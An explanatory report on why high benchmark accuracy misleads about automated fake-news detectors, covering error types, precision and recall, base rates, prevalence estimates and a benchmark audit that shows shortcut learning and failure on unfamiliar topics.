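# Why high benchmark accuracy does not make an automated fake-news detector fit for use, and what its two kinds of error cost

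## What a fake-news detector does and how its errors are counted

An automated fake-news detector is a program that judges whether a news story, social-media post or single claim is false, or estimates how likely it is to be false. Interest in such programs grew after the 2016 US presidential election, when false stories reached large audiences on social media. Researchers usually test a detector on a benchmark, a fixed collection of items already labeled "true" or "false". The most prominently reported score is usually accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Scores above 95% are common.

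A detector can flag a true story as false (a false positive) or let a false story through (a false negative). Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, which makes it easy to misread.

In October 2026, for example, Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026), a press release from an academic publisher, announced a detector by Y. D. Jonnala and J. S. Devi with accuracy above 98% on two datasets, and explained this as "missing just one or two fake news items in every 100". 刘 (2026), in *测试中AI系统判断真假新闻准确率较高*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, placed the team at the Koneru Lakshmaiah Education Foundation in India and changed the explanation slightly, saying that out of every 100 news items, the system would miss one or two false ones. The explanation is flawed, but there is no particular reason to doubt the 98% itself. The paper appeared in Inderscience's *International Journal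 of Information and Computer Security*, which uses double-blind review, and the figure is ordinary for this kind of test.

Take a test set of 1,000 stories, 500 false and 500 true, and a detector that gets 20 verdicts wrong. Its accuracy is 98%. If all 20 mistakes are false stories that it let through, it missed 4 in every 100 false stories and never flagged a true one. If all 20 are true stories that it flagged, it missed nothing, and 4 in every 100 true stories got a "false" verdict. More generally, writing $\pi$ for the share of test items that are false,

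$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times (\text{share of false items flagged}) + (1-\pi) \times (\text{share of true items passed}).$$

So a detector with 98% accuracy can have any miss rate from zero up to $0.02/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of test items that are false. The maximum is 4% when half the test items are false and 20% when a tenth are.

If Inderscience meant that the detector misses one or two of every 100 *false* stories, its explanation follows from the accuracy only if the detector makes both kinds of error at the same rate. In that case, it also flags one or two of every 100 true stories, which the release does not mention. 刘's version, which counts misses per 100 stories of any kind, holds as an upper limit because misses cannot outnumber total errors. It is accurate as an estimate only if the detector never flags a true story. Precision and recall would resolve the question, but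 Inderscience published neither in the release.

Other coverage has the same gap. Gautam's November 2026 article, *Indore IIM Researchers Develop AI Model To Detect Fake News*, led with 79% accuracy on a collection of 72,095 news items. That detector may well be much worse than the one with 98% accuracy, but the two percentages don't show which is more likely to flag a true story.

### What detectors look at, and what happens after a verdict

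"Fake news" has no agreed definition. *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, an early survey of the field (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017), defines it narrowly as a news article that is intentionally and verifiably false. This excludes satire that readers will recognise as such, honest mistakes, and conspiracy theories that nobody can confirm or refute. The survey then defines detection as a function that returns 1 for a fake article and 0 for anything else.

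Some statements are only partly true, so whoever prepares a benchmark has to decide which of them to count as false. LIAR is a benchmark of short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact graded on a six-step scale, which includes "barely true" and "half true". *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) follows the usual convention of counting "barely true" as false and "half true" as true. Under that convention, a detector makes an error if it labels a "barely true" statement true or a "half true" statement false.

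Detectors differ mainly in the information they use. Many read only the words of the item, on the assumption that people write false stories differently from true ones. The October system is of this type. It removes web addresses, punctuation and very common words, then passes the remaining text to a transformer encoder, a neural network that represents each word in relation to the words around it. A separate search procedure, the "deer-hunting optimisation algorithm" (modelled on how hunters track prey), finds good settings for the network automatically. The system never checks facts. Because this approach needs only the article, it can run as soon as a story appears. Its weakness, as Shu and colleagues point out, is that people who write fake news try to make it look like real news, and may cite true evidence in a context where it supports a false claim.

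Other detectors use an article's source and spread instead. Shu and colleagues describe these data as a profile of the publisher, with features such as its name, web domain and age, and a record of the user, post and time of each share. A program can learn from them which accounts tend to pass on false stories, or what the early spread of a hoax looks like. However, the data are noisy and incomplete, and a story that nobody has shared yet has no spread to analyse, even though a warning would do the most good in the first hours.

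A detector can also compare the claim with evidence. It searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and estimates whether they support or contradict the claim. This is the closest approach to what a human fact-checker does, and the only one of these approaches that bears directly on whether the claim is true. But it needs existing evidence, and news is often about events too recent for any reference source to cover. Designers can combine the approaches. Inderscience mentions that future work on the October system might add links between content and the users who post it, as well as images and video, which the system cannot currently handle.

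A detector's verdict affects people only when someone acts on it. A platform might use the verdict to decide which items human fact-checkers see first, or it might label the item, show it to fewer people, cut off its advertising income or remove it. Inderscience describes two of these uses, speeding up manual fact-checking and letting social media platforms "screen out" misleading claims, and a mistake has very different effects in each. A true story wrongly flagged for a fact-checker wastes some of that person's time, but if the platform screens it out automatically, readers never see it. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) describes tools that a west African think tank developed for local media and the public. These differ from both uses because the verdict goes to a journalist or reader, who can then decide what to make of it.

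### One table of results, worked through

Verma set out to audit a popular benchmark rather than promote a new detector, so he used a simple method and published complete results, including the full count of errors.

The benchmark is the ISOT "Fake and Real News" corpus. It pairs 21,417 articles from the Reuters news agency, labelled true, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged, labelled false. Verma removed duplicates and very short texts, which left 38,826 articles, 46.1% of them false. He then divided these at random into three parts, keeping the proportion of false articles the same in each:

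- 27,177 training articles, from which the detector learns. It sees the text and the label.
- 3,883 validation articles, on which Verma compared several candidate detectors and picked one.
- 7,766 test articles, which he kept aside until the choice was final.

Some articles are held back for testing because a program can do well on its training articles simply by memorising them. Removing the duplicates before the split kept copies of training articles out of the test set. A good test score therefore shows that the detector has learned something that carries over to unseen articles from the same collection. Every true article in this collection comes from a single agency, so the detector may have learned mostly to recognise the agency.

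Verma's detector turns each article into a long list of numbers, one for each of 50,000 words and two-word phrases. A number is high when the phrase is frequent in that article and rare in the corpus as a whole. The detector multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the article if the total is above zero:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad \text{flag if } s(x) > 0.$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Training finds the weights. The version Verma selected, a "passive-aggressive" classifier, goes through the training articles one at a time. It leaves the weights unchanged if it gets an article right by a comfortable margin, and otherwise shifts them just far enough to correct the mistake, up to a fixed limit.

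On the 7,766 test articles it produced these results:

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stories | 3,536 | 44 | 3,580 |
| True stories | 24 | 4,162 | 4,186 |
| Total | 3,560 | 4,206 | 7,766 |

In the standard names for the four inner cells, "positive" means "flagged as false". The 3,536 false stories that the detector caught are *true positives* (TP), and the 44 it missed are *false negatives* (FN). The 24 true stories that it flagged are *false positives* (FP), and the 4,162 it passed are *true negatives* (TN). All the usual measures are calculated from these four counts.

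| Measure | In words | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | $\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$ | 7,698 / 7,766 = 99.12% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that really are false | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | 3,536 / 3,560 = 99.33% |
| Recall | Share of false items that the detector flags | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | 3,536 / 3,580 = 98.77% |
| False positive rate | Share of true items that the detector flags | $\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$ | 24 / 4,186 = 0.57% |
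| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | $\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$ | 99.05% |

This detector misses 1.23 in every 100 fake stories, about 40% more than its accuracy of 99.12% suggests. Its overall error rate is lower because it is wrong about only 0.57 in every 100 true stories. A press officer who explained the accuracy the way Inderscience explained the October detector's would have said, wrongly, that it "misses fewer than one fake story in every 100". The gap between the miss rate and the overall error rate is small here because the detector is so accurate on this test set and because the two classes are of similar size.

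It is wider for another of Verma's candidates. He trained four classifiers on identical articles, and the number of mistakes of each kind follows from the precision and recall that he reports for each:

| Classifier | Accuracy | False stories missed (of 3,580) | True stories flagged (of 4,186) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive-aggressive | 99.12% | 44 | 24 |
| Linear support vector | 99.09% | 47 | 24 |
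| Logistic regression | 98.30% | 99 | 33 |
| Naive Bayes | 95.92% | 151 | 166 |

Logistic regression, like the detector in the press release, has "accuracy above 98%". It misses 2.8 of every 100 false stories, which is more than "one or two", and it makes three times as many misses as false alarms. Naive Bayes makes slightly more false alarms than misses. The accuracy column doesn't show either imbalance.

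Precision and the false positive rate are the two measures people most often confuse, since both concern true stories that the detector flagged. The false positive rate is the share of all true stories that were flagged, here 24 of 4,186, or 0.57%. A publisher who prints only true stories needs this rate to know how often the detector will flag them. An editor deciding whether to trust a flag needs the precision, which is the share of flags that are right. In this test, 24 of the 3,560 flags, or 0.67%, were wrong. The two error percentages are close only because the test set contains nearly as many false stories as true ones, and they differ widely when false stories are rare. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, raises the editor's question about a tool that detects machine-written text, after a public accusation that a language model wrote a prize-winning short story. She asks what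 a claim of accuracy means for the tool's output on one particular text, which a high overall accuracy does not answer.

The meaning of precision and recall also depends on which class a paper calls "positive". *A Robust Hybrid Ensemble Model with Deep Feature Engineering Techniques* reports 98.75% accuracy, 97.7% precision and 100% recall on FA-KES, another fake-news benchmark. Recall of 100% means that the detector missed no positive items, so all its mistakes were of the same kind. If "positive" means "flagged as false", those mistakes were true stories that it flagged. Some papers use "positive" for true stories, and under that convention the mistakes were false stories that it missed. The rate of these mistakes can be worked out from the three percentages. The wrong verdicts are 1.25% of all items and 2.3% of the positive verdicts, so positive verdicts make up a little over half the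 test set, and the detector got about 2.7% of the negative class wrong. Depending on the convention, it either flagged about 2.7% of the true stories or missed about 2.7% of the false ones.

F1 compresses precision and recall into one number. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging almost everything (high recall, poor precision) in a test set where false stories are a minority, or by flagging only a handful of obvious hoaxes. Written in terms of the counts, it is

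$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

FP and FN enter this formula in the same way, so F1 treats flagging a true story and missing a false one as equally bad, an assumption its users seldom defend. TN does not appear in the formula, so a detector that correctly passed four thousand true stories would have the same F1 as one that passed four million, if the other three counts were unchanged.

With only 24 and 44 errors, some of this could be luck. To check, Verma drew 2,000 new samples from the test set and recomputed the scores on each. In 95% of them, recall fell between 98.39% and 99.13%, and precision between 99.05% and 99.58%. The passive-aggressive and support vector classifiers are too close to separate statistically, so the higher-scoring one can't be called the better detector. These intervals measure only the luck of which ISOT articles ended up in the test set, not how well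 the detector would do on articles from elsewhere.

### Moving the threshold

Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold. The threshold was a total of zero for Verma's detector, and it is often 0.5 for detectors with scores between 0 and 1. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the detector, but doing so trades one kind of error for the other.

An invented example with eight stories is enough to see this. A detector has given them the following scores:

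| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story is really | false | false | true | false | true | false | true | true |

Here are the results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | False stories missed | True stories flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
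| 0.60 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 67% | 100% | 80% | 75% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the detector flags no true stories but misses half the false ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 catches every false story but also flags half the true ones. A platform that removed stories automatically would have good reason to prefer the high threshold, while one that wanted a list for its fact-checkers might prefer the low one. Accuracy is 75% in every row, so it can't help in choosing between them. F1 rises as the threshold falls, even though the number of mistakes stays at two, because its formula includes the false stories caught but not the true stories correctly passed.

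Moving the threshold would barely have improved results on the ISOT test set. The best threshold would have raised the passive-aggressive classifier's F1 from 0.9905 to 0.9918, and finding it requires the test labels, which nobody has for live news.

Choosing a threshold sensibly is easier if the scores mean something. A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 really are false:

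$$P(\text{item is false} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a detector is calibrated, a user who wants each flagged story to have at least a 90% chance of being false can set the threshold at 0.9. This does not work with Verma's passive-aggressive classifier, because the total it computes is not a probability. A story that scores 2 is more likely to be false than one that scores 1, but the scores do not show how likely either is to be false. Logistic regression converts its total into a number between 0 and 1, which Verma treats as calibrated.

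A detector can rank stories correctly without being well calibrated. If the detector in the example halved all its scores, the stories would stay in the same order, but the highest score would be 0.475, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag nothing.

Because so much depends on the threshold, researchers often add measures that do not require one. The most common is ROC-AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false story gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. The eight stories make 16 such pairs, and the false story has the higher score in 13 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5. Verma's detector reached 0.9995 on the ISOT test set, so it put about one pair in 2,000 in the wrong order.

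Average precision is less familiar but probably more useful here. To calculate it, we go down the list from the highest score and, at each false story, work out what share of the stories so far are false. In the example, the false stories are in places 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. The average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.85.

Of the two measures, only average precision depends on how common false stories are. If each true story in the example were replaced by ten with the same score, the ROC-AUC would still be 0.81, because a random false story would be just as likely to outscore a random true one. The average precision would drop to 0.60, because ten true stories at 0.80 would now rank ahead of the false story at 0.70. Verma therefore considers average precision more informative when false stories are uncommon. Neither measure shows how a detector performs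 at the threshold its operators have set. In one of Verma's harder tests, on articles about topics the detector had not trained on, the ROC-AUC was still 0.987, but about 30% of the detector's flags were wrong. He recommends that researchers publish the average precision alongside the results at the threshold in use.

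## Why many flags are wrong when false stories are rare

A detector's precision depends on the share of incoming stories that are false, even if the detector never changes. When false stories are rare, a small error rate on true stories can produce more wrong flags than there are false stories.

### From error rates to precision

Write $\pi$ for prevalence, the share of items in the stream that are false, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate. Out of $N$ items, $\pi N$ are false, and the detector flags $R\pi N$ of those. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are true, and it flags $F(1-\pi)N$ of those. Precision follows from these two counts, and $N$ cancels:

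$$\text{precision} = P(\text{false} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Prevalence is the probability that an item is false before the detector has scored it, and precision is the probability once the detector has flagged it. The rule is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}.$$

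So a flag multiplies the odds that a story is false by $R/F$. If a detector is right 98% of the time on both false and true stories, that factor is 0.98/0.02, or 49. Such a flag is strong evidence, but if one story in 100 is false, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the flag raises them only to about 1 to 2.

Here is what that detector does with a million items, 1% of them false:

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
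|---|---|---|---|
| False stories | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| True stories | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,600 | 970,400 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches nearly every false story, but two in three of its flags are wrong. Its accuracy is still 98%. A program that flagged nothing would score 99%, because it would be wrong only about the 10,000 false stories. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general, noting that a model can reach 99% accuracy without detecting a single true case. Flagging nothing is more accurate than using the detector whenever the detector's wrong flags outnumber its correct ones, meaning its precision is below 50%. For this detector, that happens once prevalence drops below 2%.

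The detector can still help a fact-checker decide which stories to check. On average, one in three flagged stories is false, compared with one in a hundred in the raw stream. But if someone removes every flagged story without checking it, two out of three removed stories will be true.

The next table gives the precision of this detector and of Verma's passive-aggressive classifier at four levels of prevalence. The figures for Verma's classifier are based on its ISOT test results.

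| Prevalence | Precision with 98% recall, 2% false positive rate | Precision with 98.77% recall, 0.57% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 84% | 95% |
| 1% | 33% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 15% |

If 1% of a million stories were false, Verma's classifier would catch 9,877 of the 10,000 false stories and wrongly flag 5,676 true ones. If only 0.1% were false, it would make almost six wrong flags for every correct one.

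Nearly all of the second detector's advantage comes from its lower false positive rate. At 1% prevalence, perfect recall would raise the first detector's precision only from 33% to 34%, whereas halving its false positive rate would raise it to about 50%. To reach 90% precision with 98% recall, a detector can flag at most about one true story in 900 at 1% prevalence, and one in 9,000 at 0.1%.

These calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes. One of Verma's experiments allows a rough check. He trained the same type of classifier on older ISOT articles and tested it on newer ones, 11.3% of which were false. Precision was 96.7%, close to the 95.6% that the formula gives using the rates from his main test. But on unfamiliar topics, precision was far below the formula's result, so the table's precision figures are probably too high for real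 news.

Rarity also changes what a calibrated score means. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a collection that is half false, so that 98% of the items it scores at 0.98 are false. In a stream with 1% prevalence, if nothing else about the items has changed, the odds that such an item is false are 49/99, so only about a third of these items are false. An operator who wanted each flag to have at least a 90% chance of being right would need a threshold of about 0.999. An operator who knows the prevalence $\pi$ can correct scores from a half-false collection by multiplying their odds by $\pi/(1-\pi)$.

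### Half-false benchmarks

Published tests rarely reveal the problem, because most benchmarks contain about as many false items as true ones. Verma's ISOT test set was close to balanced, and 43.6% of the LIAR statements he used were false. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which presents a viral-misinformation detector, used a test set of 95 short texts split roughly 55% to 45%. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (2024) describes one study with 52% real and 48% fake news. In another study it describes, on fake accounts, the researchers randomly discarded genuine users until the two groups were equal.

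Balancing true and false stories has decent reasons behind it. A program trained on a collection that is 99% true may learn to label every story true. Balance also helps with testing, because labelling is expensive. If only 1% of Verma's 7,766 test articles had been false, he would have had to estimate recall from about 78 articles. A half-false test set measures recall and the false positive rate well, but its precision, accuracy and F1 can't be assumed to hold in a stream where false stories are rare.

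The same arithmetic applies to detectors of synthetic images and video. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the example of a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On a test set that is half synthetic, 99% of its flags would be right, but at 1% prevalence only about 48% would be. They consider accuracy on balanced tests a poor guide to deployment. Neglecting prevalence in this way is called the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites 1980 work by Bar-Hillel.

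### How common false stories are

In the table above, the same detector's precision ranges from 5% to 98%, depending on how common false stories are. Researchers have measured their prevalence in real news in several ways, and the estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The best-known low estimate of how common fake news is comes from the United States. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) used data from large panels of television viewers and web users, covering January 2016 to December 2018, to measure the time people spent on media. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media, of which roughly 400 had nothing to do with news. Fake news took up about 40 seconds a day, which was 0.15% of their media time and about 1% of their news time.

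Both percentages are correct, but neither is quite what someone running a text detector needs. Most of the news time was television, 54 minutes a day against just under 10 online, and a text detector does not screen television. Measured against online news alone, the same 40 seconds come to roughly 7%. For the detector that is right 98% of the time, a prevalence of 0.15% would mean a precision of 7%, while a prevalence of 7% would mean nearly 80%. (Shares of time are only a stand-in for shares of items, but the spread is the point.)

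Allen and colleagues also counted by outlet, treating all time spent on 98 websites as time spent on fake news. Researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified these sites as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. This method counts true articles on those sites as fake. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses false claims in generally reliable outlets and in posts that link to no website.

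The alternative is to count individual stories that fact-checkers have judged false, which is more exact but leaves out everything they never checked. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French thesis on how people respond to fake news, includes a comparison of the two methods from a 2024 study of links about vaccines on Facebook. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 0.3% of the views, while links to low-credibility sites received 5.1%, so the two methods give answers that differ by a factor of 17.

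### The European measurements

Two recent surveys by a consortium of fact-checkers and academics found much higher figures on large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The first, Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), covers about 2.6 million posts from four weeks in March and April 2025. The second, *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), covers about 3.3 million posts from October 2025.

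The researchers asked each platform for a random sample of posts, but only LinkedIn supplied one. For the others, they searched for around 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, then randomly drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers labelled each post. Prevalence was the number of posts with false or misleading claims, divided by the total number of false or misleading, credible and unverifiable posts.

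The last column below applies the October figures to the detector that is right 98% of the time.

| Platform | Prevalence, March–April 2025 | Prevalence, October 2025 | Precision at the October figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25.0% | 94% |
| Facebook | 13% | 14.9% | 90% |
| YouTube | 8% | 12.3% | 87% |
| X/Twitter | 11% | 10.6% | 85% |
| Instagram | 8% | 7.7% | 80% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1.0% | 33% |

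On these numbers, the detector looks respectable everywhere except LinkedIn, but it would face a far lower prevalence if it scored every post on TikTok. A quarter of the TikTok sample was false because of how the team selected posts. They chose topics with a high risk of misinformation, and half their keywords were either ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of misleading posts ("climate scam"). They dropped any keyword of those two kinds if the first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. This suited the study's purpose of comparing false posts with legitimate ones on the same subjects. LinkedIn's figure may be low partly because its posts did not come from a keyword search.

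In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first survey to check how reliable its figures were. They put TikTok's prevalence at 20.1% with the original denominator and at 11.2% when they divided by all the posts that fact-checkers had labelled, including irrelevant, abusive and borderline ones. Prevalence also varied widely by language. Across all platforms, it was 17.5% in French and 5.0% in Spanish, and on TikTok it ranged from 43.1% in French to 7.6% in Polish. An operator who set a threshold using the French figure would get many more wrong flags than expected in Poland.

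They also simulated the effect of using different keywords. For TikTok, the 95% interval was 17.9% to 22.6% when it accounted only for sampling, and 12.6% to 25.5% when it also accounted for the choice of keywords. Disagreement between fact-checkers affected the width of the intervals less, but correcting for it changed some estimates. The estimate for French posts on Facebook, for example, rose from 16.0% to 21.3%.

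Estimates weighted by views measure how much misinformation people see, but a detector scores each post once, however many people see it. It isn't obvious whether misinformation makes up a larger or smaller share of posts than of views. Science Feedback found that on most platforms, accounts that repeatedly share misinformation get more engagement per follower than credible accounts do, but have fewer followers.

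Operators therefore can't take prevalence from any of these studies. They need the share of false items in their own stream, by their own definition of "false", and the way to get it is to have people check a random sample. Counting the detector's flags won't do. In the million-item example, the detector flagged 29,600 items, which would suggest that about 3% were false, three times the real figure. If the recall and false positive rate are known, this can be corrected:

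$$\pi = \frac{\text{share of items flagged} - F}{R - F}.$$

With the numbers from the example, (0.0296 − 0.02)/(0.98 − 0.02) gives the correct 1%. But if the false positive rate were actually 2.5% and the operator still assumed 2%, the same calculation would give about 1.5%. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn of this "low base-rate problem", in which small classification errors have a large effect on the estimate when few items are false.

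### Running the detector only on suspicious items

In the million-item example, the detector checks everything, but a platform could score only posts that are spreading fast or that users have reported. False stories are probably more common among those posts. The European surveys give this some support. Their researchers picked risky topics and widely seen posts, and on five of the six platforms they found a prevalence at which at least 80% of the 98% detector's flags would be right.

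So precision does rise. The cost is that the detector can't catch a false story that never reaches it. If $s$ is the share of all false stories that the selection picks out,

$$\text{recall over the whole stream} = s \times R,$$

where $R$ is now the detector's recall on the selected items. Even a perfect detector can't get above $s$.

Take the same million items, and suppose that users report 20,000 of them, 4,000 false and 16,000 true. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the trade:

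| | Scoring everything | Scoring reported items only |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Prevalence among them | 1% | 20% |
| False stories caught | 9,800 | 3,920 |
| False stories missed | 200 | 6,080 |
| True stories flagged | 19,800 | 320 |
| Precision | 33% | 92% |
| Recall over the whole stream | 98% | 39% |

Wrong flags almost disappear, and misses rise thirtyfold. Many platforms might accept that, depending on how a flag affects a story and how a missed false story affects its readers. But an operator who measured recall only on the reported items would still get 98%, and would not know that the whole system was missing six in ten false stories.

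It is hard to say how large $s$ is in practice. For user reports, some indirect evidence comes from tiplines, where people forward suspicious messages to a fact-checking organisation. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite earlier research which found that different tiplines had few users in common, and that new users kept sending in content nobody had submitted before. This suggests that any single reporting channel covers only part of what is circulating.

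Selecting posts by popularity is easier to justify, at least if what matters is how many people see a false story. A small share of false posts may account for most of the views, so a system that checked only those could have poor recall by post but good recall by view. But a post has to spread before it is selected, and the system can't prevent the views it gets before then. Lowering the threshold for "spreading fast" would catch false posts earlier, but it would also select more true stories and bring the prevalence of false ones back down.

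The example also assumes that the detector is as accurate on reported stories as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful. People report true stories that look false because of a lurid headline or a surprising claim, and those may well be the ones that a detector trained on wording gets wrong. If it flagged 10% of the reported true stories instead of 2%, wrong flags would rise from 320 to 1,600 and precision would fall from 92% to 71%. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that, when combining different kinds of evidence on images and video, agreement between two signals is informative only if one understands how the signals depend on each other. A user report followed by a flag is weaker evidence than it looks if the same headline prompted both.

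## What a high benchmark score measures

The calculations above need a detector's recall and false positive rate, and developers usually take both from a benchmark. To get from "99% on the benchmark" to "works on real news", one has to assume three things:

1. The test items are new to the detector.
2. Nobody could predict the labels without judging whether the stories are true.
3. The test items resemble the ones the detector will meet in use.

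The ways a high benchmark score can mislead have standard names. *Leakage* means that the detector's training data included test items or information that gives away their labels. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in a benchmark but has no bearing on whether the story is true, such as a news agency's house style. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the items used to build and test a detector and those it is later used on.

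In *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) applied the same simple checks to a representative group of detectors and found that results varied considerably with the dataset, the test method and the measure. They also saw signs of bias against credible small and conservative-leaning news sites. Verma's 2026 audit is useful because he tested all three assumptions on one popular benchmark, the ISOT corpus, with simple detectors whose workings anyone can inspect.

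### Copies in the test set

The ISOT files contain 6,251 duplicate articles, nearly all of them false. If a researcher splits the raw files at random, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appear word for word in the training set, and a detector can classify those correctly just by having memorized them.

So the first assumption fails, but the effect on the score is small. When Verma removed the duplicates before splitting the data, the F1 of a logistic regression model fell from 0.9935 to 0.9865. He looked only for exact copies, so 19.4% is a minimum, and lightly rewritten versions of the same agency story may remain.

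The assumption that a detector has not already seen the test data is harder to check for large language models, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of web text that may include public benchmarks. *An experimental comparison of the most popular approaches to fake news detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) gives this possible exposure as one reason to read its results cautiously.

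### Predicting the label without judging truth

Each article in the ISOT dataset has a "subject" field. The subject of every true article is either "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while the false articles have six other subjects. A detector given only this field scored a perfect F1, so the results of any study that left the field in its data don't show how well a program can classify news from its text.

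The name of the agency is nearly as good a clue. "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones. Here is what happened to logistic regression as Verma took the clues away:

| What the detector could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no text | 1.0000 |
| Title and text, raw files | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, agency name removed | 0.9886 |
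| Title and text, both removed | 0.9814 |

The last row is surprising because the score was still above 0.98 after the obvious giveaways were removed. Something else must have kept it high.

To find out what the detector relied on, Verma made the task harder in several ways. When he trained it on only 543 articles, 2% of the training set, its F1 score was still 0.933. It scored 0.927 when he gave it titles without the text, and 0.926 when he deleted the 1,000 individual words with the largest weights. A detector that depended on a few telltale words would have scored much lower in the last test, so this one was using differences in style that run through the whole text.

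Words that the detector weighted towards "true" included "said", "factbox" and the days of the week, which are news agency conventions. Words it weighted towards "false" included "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from web publishing. A Reuters reporter writes "said on Wednesday" when attributing a claim to a minister, whether or not the claim is true.

Better training on the same articles can't fix this. ISOT has no false Reuters stories and no true stories from the flagged sites, so the rule "it came from Reuters" and the rule "it is true" give the same answer for every article in the collection. Nothing in the data favours the second rule, and the first is much easier to learn. Verma puts this in terms of mutual information, $I(s;y)$, which measures how much the publisher's style $s$ reveals about the label $y$:

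$$I(s;y)_{\text{benchmark}} \gg I(s;y)_{\text{live news}}.$$

Style is of some use on live news because some outlets publish far more false stories than others, but an operator could recognise known bad outlets with a list of web addresses. The detector is supposed to handle stories from other outlets, and there relying on style produces both kinds of error. It passes false stories written like news agency reports and flags true ones from small sites that write like blogs. Anyone who works out which features a detector relies on can also imitate them.

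### Unfamiliar topics

For the third assumption, Verma split the articles by subject. He trained on Reuters' political coverage and false articles from three subjects, then tested on Reuters' world news and false articles from the other three. Of the 11,024 test articles, 11.9% were false, compared with 46.1% in the random split.

He ran the test on his passive-aggressive classifier, the simple linear detector from his main results, and on DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters that uses word order and context. The false positive rates below are calculated from his other figures.

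| | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on validation articles | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| F1 on test articles | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| Precision | 99.3% | 70.1% | 99.97% | 14.9% |
| Recall | 98.8% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.57% | 5.5% | under 0.1% | 77% |

Both detectors still caught nearly all the false stories, but they also flagged a larger share of the true ones. The linear detector's share rose about tenfold, and DistilBERT's rose to more than three quarters.

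The top row is worrying because developers choose between detectors by their validation scores, and DistilBERT had its best validation score in the setting where it failed. The validation articles came from the same topics as the training articles, as they normally must, because a developer has no labelled articles from topics that haven't come up yet. When Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, validation F1 averaged 0.9999 and test F1 averaged 0.26.

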